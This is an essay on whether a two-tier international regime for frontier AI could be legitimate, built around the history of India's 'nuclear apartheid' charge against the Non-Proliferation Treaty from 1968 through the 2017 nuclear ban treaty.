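# Can a two-tier AI regime be legitimate? The charge of technological apartheid

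## What is a two-tier AI regime, and why do critics call it apartheid?

A two-tier regime is a set of rules that gives some states rights over a technology and denies them to others. The best-known example is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which five states keep nuclear weapons and every other party promises not to acquire them. People who fear that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe have proposed similar arrangements for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few states would keep developing these systems, and the rest would give up the right to do so or accept limits on it.

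The usual names for the two groups, the haves and the have-nots, come from the nuclear debate, as does the charge of apartheid. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who soon afterwards became India's foreign minister, published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid". The blog *India and China and Nuclear Politics* (2019) quotes his complaint about a regime that "arbitrarily divided nuclear haves from have-nots".

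### Where tiers come from

A treaty creates tiers openly. Negotiators agree on a test for membership in the upper tier, and each state that ratifies the treaty accepts the duties of its tier. A state that dislikes the terms can stay out, as India has stayed out of the NPT.

A single government can also create tiers by deciding where its companies may sell. In January 2025 the US government did this with the Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. Brookings, a Washington research institute, lists the United States and 18 others at the top, with mostly unrestricted supply, and roughly two dozen countries at the bottom, among them China, Russia and Iran. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the policy researcher Lennart Heim remarked that the whole world was classified for the first time. The argument is much the same with two tiers or three, because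 either way a state's tier determines what it may have. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected the older controls on arms-embargoed countries to survive the repeal.

Export controls don't require the countries they exclude to promise anything. A country that cannot buy American chips is still free to design its own, and Takshashila Institution's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) argues that countries like India can turn denial into a long-term advantage by doing so. But nobody asks for the excluded countries' consent. Seminar's *India's approach to global export control regimes* adopts the phrase "technological containment" for such controls and notes that in most cases developed countries held the technology and developing countries went without.

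Companies also create tiers when they choose whom to serve. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, notes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that private firms make many of the most important decisions, including what to build, with what safeguards, and when to release it. A firm that offers its strongest model only to selected customers creates haves and have-nots without any rule about states. Under the definition above, this is a regime only if a government backs the choice, though the effect on an excluded ministry or hospital may be the same. International commitments also apply only weakly to firms. Chesterman observes that in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed themselves to digital legislation that complies with international law, but only called on companies to respect human rights.

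### The Non-Proliferation Treaty in outline

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divides states into two classes by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, eighteen months after that cutoff. Five states qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Other states cannot qualify by testing a device later or through good conduct.

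Articles I and II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty set out its central exchange. The nuclear-weapon states agree not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help any other state make them. The other parties agree not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. Article I does not limit how many weapons a nuclear-weapon state may build for itself.

In return, the have-nots get two things. Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, and requires parties that can help others use it to do so, with attention to the needs of developing areas. Article VI commits every party, including the haves, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

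Unlike that phrase, Article III sets deadlines. It requires the have-nots, and only them, to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. For the original parties, talks on each inspection agreement had to begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the agreement had to take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks. The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament and does not provide for inspections to verify it.

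Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It also required the parties to decide after twenty-five years how long the treaty would last, and on 11 May 1995 they decided to continue it indefinitely. After that, the have-nots could no longer use an expiry date to put pressure on the nuclear-weapon states. They also have little hope of amending the treaty, because Article VIII requires the approval of every nuclear-weapon state.

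Most governments accepted these terms at the time. The vote list that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) printed with the treaty shows four UN members against and 21 abstaining. India, Brazil, Argentina and France abstained, though the treaty would have placed France among the haves.

### Why AI writers borrow the model, and where it fits badly

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Their overlapping reasons for the comparison are that both technologies have civilian and military uses, and that the nuclear case is the nearest precedent for harm on a global scale. The comparison also suggests a way to monitor AI. Nuclear inspectors watch uranium and plutonium because a bomb needs them, and frontier AI similarly needs compute, the chips and processing capacity used to train and run models. Governments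 may be able to count chips because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain.

Some of the resulting proposals copy the nuclear regime's tiers as well as its tools. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a plan by Cullen O'Keefe in which member states regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of essential inputs to non-members. She also describes an "NPT+", which would combine a limited spread of advanced AI with benefit-sharing. Such plans depend on a club of advanced states, and Hatz warns that clubs risk creating or deepening global stratification, a criticism the nuclear regime has long faced.

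An AI regime could, however, use the tools of nuclear control without dividing countries into tiers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) draws on nuclear inspection and supply tracking to propose a way of stopping training runs above a set amount of compute anywhere in the world. Founding Fuel's *India's AI Gambit* goes further and proposes an "inverse" NPT, in which India would rally the Global South behind a worldwide ceiling of 10^28 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps in training a model), about 100,000 times what India's own language models use. Such a ceiling would formally apply to every country but in practice restrain only those leading in AI.

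The differences between nuclear technology and AI affect whether tiers are fair. A state that renounces nuclear weapons can keep its nuclear power stations, and the bargain in Article IV depends on that separation. Frontier AI is a general economic technology whose uses are harder to separate, since a single model may write business software, help a chemist and assist a hacker. A have-not that renounces it could therefore give up a good part of its economic future. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, reports that many people in developing countries worry less about misuse of AI than about "missed uses" and being left behind. Allowing have-nots to use frontier systems but not develop them would leave them dependent on the haves for access, on terms that the haves could change.

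The frontier also moves every few months, whereas the NPT's test depends on a single event before a single date. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, the compute behind top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years. They mention 10^25 operations as a possible initial ceiling, but concede that better algorithms would soon make any fixed number obsolete, so a panel of experts would have to revise it. If the panel lowers the ceiling as algorithms improve, a laboratory in a have-not state could break the rule with the same chips and plans that were lawful a year earlier. If the panel leaves the ceiling alone, the have-nots' permitted systems get better, but haves exempt from the ceiling may pull away faster. Any given capability also gets cheaper with time, so being shut out of today's frontier may matter much less to the have-nots in five years, unless the early lead proves permanent.

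The haves in AI also differ from those in the nuclear regime, because private firms hold the technology, whereas nuclear-weapon states own their weapons and can make promises about them. Chesterman notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022. A government that promised restraint or benefit-sharing under an AI treaty would be promising on behalf of companies, and would need domestic law to make them comply. The privilege would also go first to those companies and their shareholders, which makes it harder to defend as a burden that a state carries for everyone's safety.

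Hatz replies to critics of the nuclear analogy that it can be useful without fitting closely, since we also learn something by finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a fair defence of studying the NPT, but it gives little support to copying the treaty's division of rights, because the differences between nuclear technology and AI mostly increase what the have-nots lose.

### Three complaints in one word

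Apartheid was the system of racial rule in South Africa from 1948 until the early 1990s. Rennie Naidoo, in Wits University's *Could AI create a new form of inequality in South Africa?* (2026), recalls that it separated people by law and also shaped who was "seen, heard and recognised as fully human". Applied to a treaty between states, the word is a metaphor, and people dispute whether it fits. One argument for it is that the NPT divides states by law, and by a criterion that no excluded state can ever meet. But states ratify the NPT and can leave it on three months' notice, choices that black South Africans did not have under apartheid. The NPT's criterion is also a nuclear weapons test, not race, and China met it. Another drawback of the metaphor is that it applies the name of a crime against persons to a grievance between governments, some of which treat their own people badly.

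Writers on AI mostly use milder terms, such as divides, gaps and borders. "Apartheid", the term from the nuclear debate, is still a useful name for the charge if one separates the three complaints it combines: some states own far more than others, the law allows some states what it forbids to the rest, and a few states write the rules for everybody.

Countries can have unequal shares of AI resources without any rule that restricts access. *الذكاء الاصطناعي يُسرّع وتيرة اتساع الفجوة الرقمية*, an article in the Arabic daily Asharq Al-Awsat, cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which counts more than 5,000 data centres in the United States, over ten times as many as in any other country. It also cites a World Bank figure that the United States accounted for about 87% of the world's exports of cloud computing and data storage services in 2023. Kurtenbach (2025), in *UN warns about AI becoming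 another 'Great Divergence'*, reported UN fears that AI could separate rich countries from poor ones as the Industrial Revolution did. Abolishing every export control would leave most of this inequality in place, so any remedy there is lies in money, electricity and training.

Unequal legal rights are a different kind of wrong from economic inequality, since somebody imposed them and could lift the restriction. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* makes this distinction when it calls AI infrastructure "politically gated" as well as economically concentrated. A country too poor to buy advanced chips and a country forbidden to buy them have equally few chips, but only the second has a grievance against the rule. This complaint is the closest to the apartheid metaphor, and more investment would not resolve it, because even a rich country would still be barred.

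States can be excluded from making the rules even when the rules treat everyone alike. According to Chesterman, the United Nations looked at seven leading international initiatives on AI governance in 2024 and found that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all of them, while a hundred other states were party to none. In Devex's *Mind the AI gap*, Claire Melamed of the United Nations Foundation raises the same objection to forums such as the G7 and G20. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the agenda of the 2026 India AI Impact Summit included who controls the resources AI development depends on, and how rules could serve developing nations when the leading developers of frontier models might otherwise shape those rules alone.

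A regime can be open to one of these complaints but not another. The NPT went before the whole General Assembly and most members voted for it, yet it gives states unequal rights. A worldwide compute ceiling drafted by three governments would give states equal rights but exclude nearly all of them from the drafting. Answering one complaint may therefore leave the others unanswered. Defenders of AI tiers sometimes respond to complaints about law by offering aid or cheap access, which addresses possession instead.

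### Two senses of legitimacy

Legitimacy also has more than one meaning. In the normative sense, a regime is legitimate if it has a right to be obeyed, which depends on reasons such as what it prevents, how it shares the burdens, and whether those under it had a fair say. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if the people or states under it believe it has that right. Both differ from legality. Some international lawyers defended NATO's 1999 intervention over Kosovo as "illegal but legitimate", and Chesterman recalls that Russia later cited those arguments for its purported annexation of Crimea.

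A proposal for AI tiers must meet both tests. Even a well-justified regime may fail if the have-nots see it only as an attempt to keep them down. Hatz's review includes a study by Boudreaux and colleagues of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Belief in a regime's legitimacy also matters in practice, because any AI regime would need many governments to track chips and admit inspectors. UNCTAD's *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable artificial intelligence*, a brief from the UN's trade and development body, warns that developing countries' limited influence may undermine both the legitimacy and the effectiveness of AI governance.

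The two senses of legitimacy require different evidence. Votes, ratifications and public statements are some evidence of what governments believe, though a government may sign a treaty it thinks unjust because refusing would harm it more. This evidence cannot settle whether the regime deserves obedience.

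## What was India's case against the NPT in 1968?

India argued that the treaty broke terms the UN General Assembly had already set for it. Its diplomats made the case in Geneva at the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, where the two superpowers and their allies negotiated with eight non-aligned states.

### The terms of 1965

The UN General Assembly laid down five principles for a treaty in resolution 2028 of 19 November 1965. The Lok Sabha's *Statement re. Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1967) records India's foreign minister, M. C. Chagla, reading them to the lower house of parliament in March 1967. The treaty was to have no loopholes that would let nuclear or non-nuclear powers proliferate, and was to contain an "acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between the two groups. It was to be a step towards disarmament, above all nuclear disarmament. It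 also had to include workable provisions to make it effective, and it must not hinder regional treaties that keep nuclear weapons out altogether.

Most of India's argument depended on the phrase "acceptable balance", which does not specify what has to balance what. India read it as a demand for equal restraint from the day the treaty took effect. In India's view, the treaty had to stop states with nuclear weapons from making more (called vertical proliferation at the time) as well as stop other states from making any (horizontal proliferation).

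V. C. Trivedi, who led India's delegation in 1967, thought that other governments kept misreading the demand for balance. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1967), he insisted that the non-aligned states wanted balance because they believed nothing else would stop proliferation, not as compensation for giving up the bomb. He also said that a halt to production was not disarmament, which came under a separate principle, because it would not reduce anyone's arms.

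India proposed a freeze that would have left five states with nuclear weapons and the rest without, so it was not asking for equal possession. Trivedi later conceded that such a freeze would leave the existing threat in place. An equivalent rule for AI would let leading states keep their existing models but stop everyone, including those states, from training stronger ones.

### Trivedi's speech of September 1967

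On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented a joint draft. Trivedi answered it on 28 September in a speech printed in full in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). He reminded the committee that British and French delegates had said in the 1950s that nuclear weapons would spread unless the existing powers stopped making them. He also said that until recently the United States had proposed ending production of fissile material for weapons as a first step. The superpowers now called such a halt in production impractical.

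The August draft mentioned disarmament only in its preamble, as an intention, but Article II forbade states without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them. Trivedi saw no balance "between a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other".

Supporters of the draft told him to be realistic, because the nuclear powers would never agree to limit their own weapons. He replied that "realism should be a criterion to be applied to all States". Supporters who did not expect the nuclear powers to accept limits could not expect threatened, unarmed states to welcome a treaty that made them less secure. As a forecast this was mostly wrong, since 95 states voted for the treaty the following June. The argument is stronger as a point about fairness, because anyone who accepts the refusal of strong states as fixed but expects weak states to drop theirs has already decided who must give way.

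He also appealed to a statement of principles that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on in 1961, under which no disarmament measure should give any state a military advantage, and security should be ensured equally for all. Some countries had allies with nuclear weapons, and others were far from danger. India was non-aligned and bordered China, which had tested its first bomb in October 1964. A treaty that let China keep building nuclear weapons while India renounced them would not make the two equally secure.

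But Trivedi told the same meeting that China had declared itself completely opposed to signing any non-proliferation treaty. The production halt he wanted would therefore have restrained the United States and the Soviet Union but not China, the neighbour India feared.

### The four objections

M. A. Husain was speaking for India in Geneva by early 1968. His secret note to his government, *NPT and Security Assurances* (Husain 1968), listed India's public objections to the treaty: it did not stop vertical proliferation, had no purposeful link with disarmament, would hamper peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and imposed inspections only on states without nuclear weapons.

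India's complaint about disarmament had changed since Trivedi's speech. Trivedi had accepted that the nuclear powers would not agree to a disarmament programme, and had asked only for a separate article affirming their "solemn resolve" to take meaningful measures. The superpowers then added Article VI, the promise to negotiate in good faith. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Seventy-Ninth Meeting* (1968) shows Husain repeating his earlier verdict that this was "an imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it". Unlike the non-nuclear states' definite duty under Article II, Article VI did not even say clearly what the negotiations should cover. Husain denied that India wanted full disarmament or nothing.

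Husain was right about the text. Cyprus's delegate noticed the same weakness in May 1968, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1576th Meeting*. The delegate pointed out that an earlier resolution had given a complete ban on nuclear tests the same priority as the treaty, but Article VI did not mention a ban. Still, India had received something close to what Trivedi asked for on this point, and it then asked for more.

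On inspections, Trivedi proposed simply leaving the words "non-nuclear-weapon States" out of Article III. The nuclear powers could then make inspections as thorough as they liked, provided they accepted the same for themselves. He said that if anyone deserved suspicion, it was the powerful and the armed. Burma's delegate also complained of the unequal obligations, according to New Left Review's *Aims, Limitations and Achievements*.

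India's objection on peaceful uses mainly concerned nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as excavation. Sweden's delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in June 1967 that the subject had only recently become topical and that the two older drafts had not mentioned it. The August draft barred states without nuclear weapons from such explosives as well as from weapons. Trivedi wanted every reference to peaceful explosives removed. He said India would accept international regulation of peaceful explosions if the same safeguards applied to all countries.

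Sudan's delegate gave the best reply to this in the General Assembly. A peaceful nuclear explosive requires basically the same materials and technology as a bomb, and any party can withdraw from the treaty. A state could therefore develop explosives under a civilian label, withdraw, and quickly start making weapons. Inspectors could not prevent this, because the state would have broken no rule before it left. Husain agreed in private, telling his government that the distinction between the two kinds of explosion was "scientifically untenable".

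### Who first said "atomic apartheid"?

India's weakest objection to the NPT, over peaceful nuclear explosions, produced its most famous phrase. The United States had offered to sell explosion technology or services to states that would have to give up developing their own. *NPT@50* (Kumar 2020), an issue brief from a defence institute in New Delhi, reports that India dismissed these proposals as "atomic apartheid" and an "atomic commercial super-monopoly".

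Kumar credits both phrases to Husain, at meeting 298 of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva in May 1967 and at meeting 370 in February 1968. Husain did speak at meeting 370, since two weeks later he referred to his statement there. The earlier credit is doubtful. The committee's *Final verbatim record of the 298th meeting* (1967) gives the date as 23 May 1967. Trivedi was speaking for India in the committee nine days later, and the list of those present on 27 June names three Indian delegates, none of them Husain. Trivedi's September speech also complains about a "super-commercial monopoly", which is very close to the second phrase. Trivedi probably coined at least some of this language and Husain adopted it, though Kumar is the only source for the word "apartheid" itself.

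Whoever coined the phrase aimed it at limits on peaceful technology. It later came to stand for the whole division between nuclear haves and have-nots, as in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), which defended India's nuclear tests of that year. The original complaint is closer to the dispute over AI, because India said it needed the technology for economic development, and the technology's civilian and dangerous uses were as hard to separate as AI's are.

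Indians were already comparing the nuclear order to the caste system. When Chagla addressed parliament in March 1967, the socialist leader Ram Manohar Lohia called the five nuclear powers, including China, Brahmins and the rest bhangis, a caste of sweepers whom Hindu society treated as untouchable. He also alleged racial discrimination, saying that the white powers exploded their bombs in the Pacific, where Asians and other people of colour lived, and never in the Atlantic. He was exaggerating, since the United States had also tested in Nevada. Lohia concluded that states should either abolish nuclear weapons or let every country develop them.

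Chagla replied that India belonged to "an intermediate caste", because it could build a bomb and had chosen not to. His joke points to a flaw in the comparison with caste. Before the treaty, a state could move up by its own efforts, as China had just done, but the treaty's cutoff date made each state's rank permanent.

### The secret papers of April 1968

Three government papers show how India prepared for the General Assembly's debate on the treaty. The earliest is Husain's note, which the archive dates to 11 April. A committee of senior civil servants discussed it, and Husain (1968) reported their conclusions in *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Brief Answers*. The archive dates this second paper to 4 April, which must be wrong, since it refers to Husain's note as already written. Kumar dates it to 18 April. P. N. Haksar (1968), secretary to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, drew up the final version,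 *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, on 20 April.

All three papers assume that India will not sign. Kumar infers that the government made up its mind before the superpowers presented their joint text in March. The papers don't prove that, since they date from April, but India had certainly decided before the General Assembly took up the treaty. The decision was not quite final, as Husain wanted the atomic energy department to study what India should ask for if it ever had to sign.

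Husain advised the delegation not to propose amendments, because that would imply that India would sign if it got them. If other states proposed stronger terms on disarmament, India would vote for them and then explain that they did not go far enough. Haksar added that "it is safe to predict that they will not".

Husain also called India's stand on vertical proliferation, its central argument, "purely tactical" and said it did not carry much conviction. Most governments thought the treaty dealt only with the spread of weapons to new states, and did not share India's reading of resolution 2028. Washington and Moscow had also told India privately that they had to keep their lead over China as long as China remained a threat. If they were right, the production halt India was demanding might even have made India less safe. Haksar still told the delegation to give special emphasis to vertical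 proliferation.

Haksar instructed the delegation neither to overplay nor to underplay the Chinese threat, and not to mention Pakistan at all. Husain feared that if the delegation overplayed the threat, other governments would take it for India's real reason for opposing the treaty and try to remove it by offering security assurances. He also feared that talk of a Chinese threat would strengthen the demand at home for an Indian bomb.

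### The vote

On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly approved the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, including India's. Some of the treaty's supporters shared some of India's criticisms, so the vote does not show that most states rejected them. Sudan co-sponsored the resolution but said it would have preferred limits on the nuclear powers' production. It feared that the alternative to an imperfect treaty was no treaty, as more states became able to build a bomb. Cyprus agreed that the treaty lacked balance but announced that it would sign anyway. The resolution's sponsors addressed some of the unease by adding a paragraph on the sovereign equality of states and changing "endorses" to "commends".

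Cyprus also had an answer to Trivedi's contrast between platitude and prohibition. Quoting the American professor Arthur Larson, its delegate said that the main exchange was among the have-nots. Each gives up the bomb and in return gets an assurance that its neighbours will not acquire one. On this view, a have-not can gain a lot from the treaty even if the haves give almost nothing.

I think this is the strongest reply anyone made to India in 1968, but it applied less well to India than to most countries. Cyprus had no prospect of building a bomb and gained from any restraint by its neighbours. China, the neighbour that worried India most, already had nuclear weapons and would keep them under the treaty. A treaty that bound Pakistan would have given India part of the benefit Larson described, but India's delegates had orders to keep quiet about Pakistan.

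### Principle or pretext?

Kumar concludes that the refusal was shrewd statecraft presented as idealism. Older evidence suggests the same. Weiss's *India and the NPT* quotes Nehru saying in 1948 that India should develop atomic energy for peace, but that pious sentiments would not stop it from using that energy otherwise if compelled. Homi Bhabha, who ran the nuclear programme, told a colleague that India must have the capability.

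Other evidence fits this reading less well. An official who wants to calm the public demand for a bomb, as Husain did, is not obviously preparing to build one. *India's Nuclear Limbo as a Normative Challenge to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that India challenged the regime by not building nuclear weapons between its explosion of May 1974 and at least 1983, because the regime's supporters assumed that any state able to build them would do so. In a top-secret paper, Haksar told the prime minister that India had as much right to nuclear weapons as anybody, that they were neither necessary nor desirable, and that refusing to sign would be a protest against the arms race. He also told the delegation to use these passages in its public statements, so they were written partly for the public and are weaker evidence of what he believed.

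If Kumar is right that India's motive was mainly self-interest, then on one view its argument fails. If no realistic amendment would have satisfied India, the faults it listed were not why it stayed out, and correcting them would not have brought it in. Negotiators who make concessions to win over such a critic may get nothing in return.

The opposite view is that an argument is no weaker because the speaker gains from it. The unequal duties are written into the treaty. Romania, a member of the Soviet alliance, warned at the same meeting as Trivedi that a treaty without disarmament measures would "legalize the division of the world into nuclear and non-nuclear States". The superpowers that drafted the treaty had interests of their own, so self-interest can't be a reason to dismiss only its critics. Trivedi claimed that the treaty neglected the security of states like India, so India's interest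 in its own security was already part of his argument.

The second view seems right about whether the treaty was fair. The April papers do make India's refusal weaker evidence of what governments sincerely believed about the treaty's legitimacy, but that is a separate question from fairness. They also weaken parts of the argument itself, because some of Husain's admissions concerned its merits rather than India's motives. If peaceful explosives are indistinguishable from bombs, the objection to banning them fails. If most governments did not think that resolution 2028 required a production halt, India could propose one as fairer but could not claim that the General Assembly had already required it. The complaints about one-sided inspection and the weak disarmament clause still hold, regardless of why India made them.

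Whether India would have signed a treaty that stopped production on both sides is impossible to say, since the superpowers never offered one.

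## What became of the charge between India's tests and the nuclear ban treaty?

India called its nuclear explosion of May 1974 peaceful, but the device's chief designer, Raja Ramanna, admitted in October 1997 that it had been a weapon, as Karp noted in *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* (1998). For more than twenty years India stopped just short of becoming an open nuclear power, until it conducted five tests on 11 and 13 May 1998. Pakistan tested its own devices at the end of the month. Jaswant Singh's essay that autumn gave the charge of apartheid a new purpose.

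### Singh's argument

Singh began with two treaty decisions of the 1990s. In his view, the indefinite extension of the NPT in 1995 had made five nuclear arsenals permanently legitimate. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which forbids all nuclear explosions, came only after more than 2,000 tests. India had asked for a test ban in 1954, but Singh thought that a ban so late, with no link to disarmament, would preserve the existing nuclear hierarchy. He called coercive the clause that kept the treaty from taking effect until 44 listed states, including India, had joined. The clause did not legally oblige India to do anything, but it made India one of the states that others could blame if the treaty failed.

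The five say they keep nuclear weapons to deter attack. If deterrence works in the West, he asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" If the five replied that deterrence does not work, they would have no reason to keep their own weapons. Otherwise they must name a difference between India and themselves that matters more than the date of a first test.

Singh used the word "apartheid" for the divide between countries that nuclear weapons protected and countries without that protection. He described a protected group stretching from Vancouver to Vladivostok, and added the rest of the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia, which he placed under the American deterrent. China had weapons of its own. That left only Africa and southern Asia unprotected, and he called these "differentiated standards of national security" a sort of international nuclear apartheid. On this account,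 Japan belongs with the haves although it owns no nuclear weapons.

Africa is a problem for this argument. Most African governments were also outside every nuclear umbrella, but they decided they were better off without the bomb and in 1996 signed a treaty to make their continent a nuclear-weapon-free zone. India's particular trouble was that, as Singh complained, it lay between two nuclear powers.

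Singh concluded that the world should choose either universal disarmament or equal security for everyone. Washington had an answer that did not assume Indians were less responsible than other people. Brookings' *The Lost Half Century* (2004) is the opening chapter of a book by Strobe Talbott, the US deputy secretary of state who negotiated with Singh after the tests. Talbott explains the American fear that if India felt it had to have a bomb, other countries would conclude that they must have one too. Even if deterrence worked for each owner, every new one could make the world more dangerous. That is a good reason to stop the spread at any number, but it does not explain why the first five should be the ones to keep their weapons, and it also implies that the world would be safer with four owners than with five.

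Singh's argument would also justify nuclear weapons for Pakistan and any other state with a nuclear-armed rival, since each could ask the same question about deterrence. Singh accepted that Pakistan was now a nuclear weapons state, yet he accused China of "a flagrant violation of the NPT" for helping it become one. He could fairly hold China to a promise it had made, but he was relying on a rule against spreading the bomb while arguing that the regime to which the rule belonged was unjust.

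### From abolishing the tiers to joining the upper one

In the last part of the essay, headed "Join the Club", Singh wrote that being a nuclear weapons state is an objective reality, not a status for others to grant. Under the NPT's 1967 cutoff, however, India could own the weapons without ever gaining that status in law.

India now offered some restraint. Singh promised that it would conduct no more tests, would agree with any country not to use nuclear weapons first, and would negotiate a treaty to end production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need. When Trivedi demanded a halt to production in 1967, India had no weapons, so the burden would have fallen entirely on other countries. By 1998 India had carried out the tests it wanted, and a halt would also have hindered any state that tried to follow its example.

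Singh still supported disarmament. He listed India's proposals since 1954, including a 1988 plan for eliminating nuclear weapons in phases, and said that this commitment distinguished India from the other nuclear powers. Universal disarmament would abolish the tiers, but it was not in prospect, so the case for testing rested on "equal security". Used in this way, equal security moved India into the upper tier and left some 180 parties to the NPT in the lower one.

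India's diplomacy after the tests fits this reading. Talbott and Singh met fourteen times in two and a half years. Talbott writes that India was waiting for a weary United States to accept it as a "fully responsible and fully entitled member of the international community". He concedes that Singh came closer to his objective than Talbott did to his own. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their restrictions on trade with states outside the NPT.

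A middle power that calls AI tiers apartheid may therefore want to abolish them, or it may only want a place in the top one. If it only wants a place, offering it one would meet its demand, but the states left in the lower tier might lose their most capable spokesman.

### Opponents of the "anti-imperialist" bomb

Some of the harshest criticism of this reasoning came from South Asia. Himal Southasian's *Doomsday clock* rejected the claim that India was fighting nuclear apartheid with an "anti-imperialist" bomb. It cited Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee's letter explaining the tests to President Clinton. Vajpayee gave regional reasons, saying that China had attacked India 36 years earlier and had since helped Pakistan to arm. He also proposed cooperation with the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a protest against the nuclear club. The article adds that India had until then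 considered nuclear deterrence "abhorrent", and that better relations with China and other neighbours had made India safer than a decade before.

The letter is weaker evidence than it looks, because a prime minister writing to Washington would choose reasons that Washington might accept. But Karp agreed that the threat to India was receding, and noted that China had recently abandoned its only missile programme aimed specifically at India. He attributed the tests to domestic pressure from a public that wanted recognition and a weapons establishment that had already prepared for tests in 1995. Singh denied any electoral motive, arguing that one simple low-yield device would have been enough to please voters. This is a fair reply to the charge of vote-seeking, but it does not address Karp's point about the weapons establishment, which wanted advanced designs and needed a cabinet that would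 agree.

If Indians wanted status, the bomb may have been a poor way to get it. Pravada's *nuclear power and human security*, an essay in a Sri Lankan journal, calls it a fallacy to think that a country with nuclear weapons is entitled to a permanent seat on the Security Council just because all five permanent members have them. The UN Charter assigned those seats in June 1945, a few weeks before the first nuclear test. The essay also points to Brazil and Argentina, which gave up fairly well developed nuclear programmes when their military regimes ended.

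The political scientist Shampa Biswas criticised the phrase in a 2001 article, "'Nuclear Apartheid' as Political Position: Race as a Postcolonial Resource?". She accepts that the nuclear order resembles older colonial rankings. But she argues that the phrase also lent India's government the moral authority of the struggle against racism, and presented Indians as a single wronged people while the ruling party was dividing them by religion. That party, the BJP, grew out of the political wing of a movement which, according to Brookings, was built on the principle that India could unite only through Hindu supremacy.

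Biswas's objection does not refute the complaint about unequal rules, since a state can suffer from one hierarchy and enforce another. She does not defend the NPT either, and argues in her 2014 book *Nuclear desire* that well-meant efforts to stop the spread of the bomb distract attention from a global hierarchy that serves powerful states and capitalist interests. She told the online magazine Jadaliyya that she is a nuclear abolitionist, so admitting India to the upper tier would not satisfy her.

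### A ban that treats every state alike

Abolitionists eventually put the complaint about unfairness into a treaty of their own. At three conferences in 2013 and 2014, non-nuclear governments and campaigners shifted the discussion from the security of states to the effects of a nuclear explosion on people. A bomb causes the same burns and radiation sickness whoever owns it, so an argument based on those effects gives no reason to exempt five states. Some abolitionists also kept the racial critique. *Notes on Nuclear Weapons* (2022) argues that gendered and racialised myths about power sustain nuclear weapons, and it calls for abolishing the weapons rather than sharing them more fairly.

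On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021 and binds every party to the same prohibitions. According to the UN's *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to Hold Third Meeting*, parties may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They also may not let another state deploy such weapons on their territory. The ban on deployment would affect some of the protected allies whom Singh counted among the privileged.

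The nuclear ban treaty is gaining members slowly. The UN's *Second Meeting of State Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2023) counted 69 parties. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that there were 75 when the treaty's first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, and that another 26 states had signed but not yet joined. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

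India's absence is especially awkward because of what Singh said in 1998. He cited India's membership of the conventions against chemical and biological weapons as proof of its commitment to treaties that treat all states alike, and he promised that India would be in the forefront of calls for a nuclear equivalent. But India took no part in negotiating the 2017 treaty. Its government said it preferred a verifiable convention negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where the nuclear powers sit and any member can block a decision. This is consistent with Singh's position, because he demanded universal disarmament, and a ban that China and Pakistan ignore is not universal. But the other eight nuclear-armed states can make the same argument, and then each waits for the others.

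South Africa, which lived under apartheid, took the opposite course. It is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then voluntarily destroyed them, as its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, recalled when South Africa presided over the 2026 conference. *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (Africanews, 2026) quotes him on "the apartheid nuclear bomb". Lamola uses the word to describe the government that built the weapon, whereas Singh used it for an order that left India unprotected.

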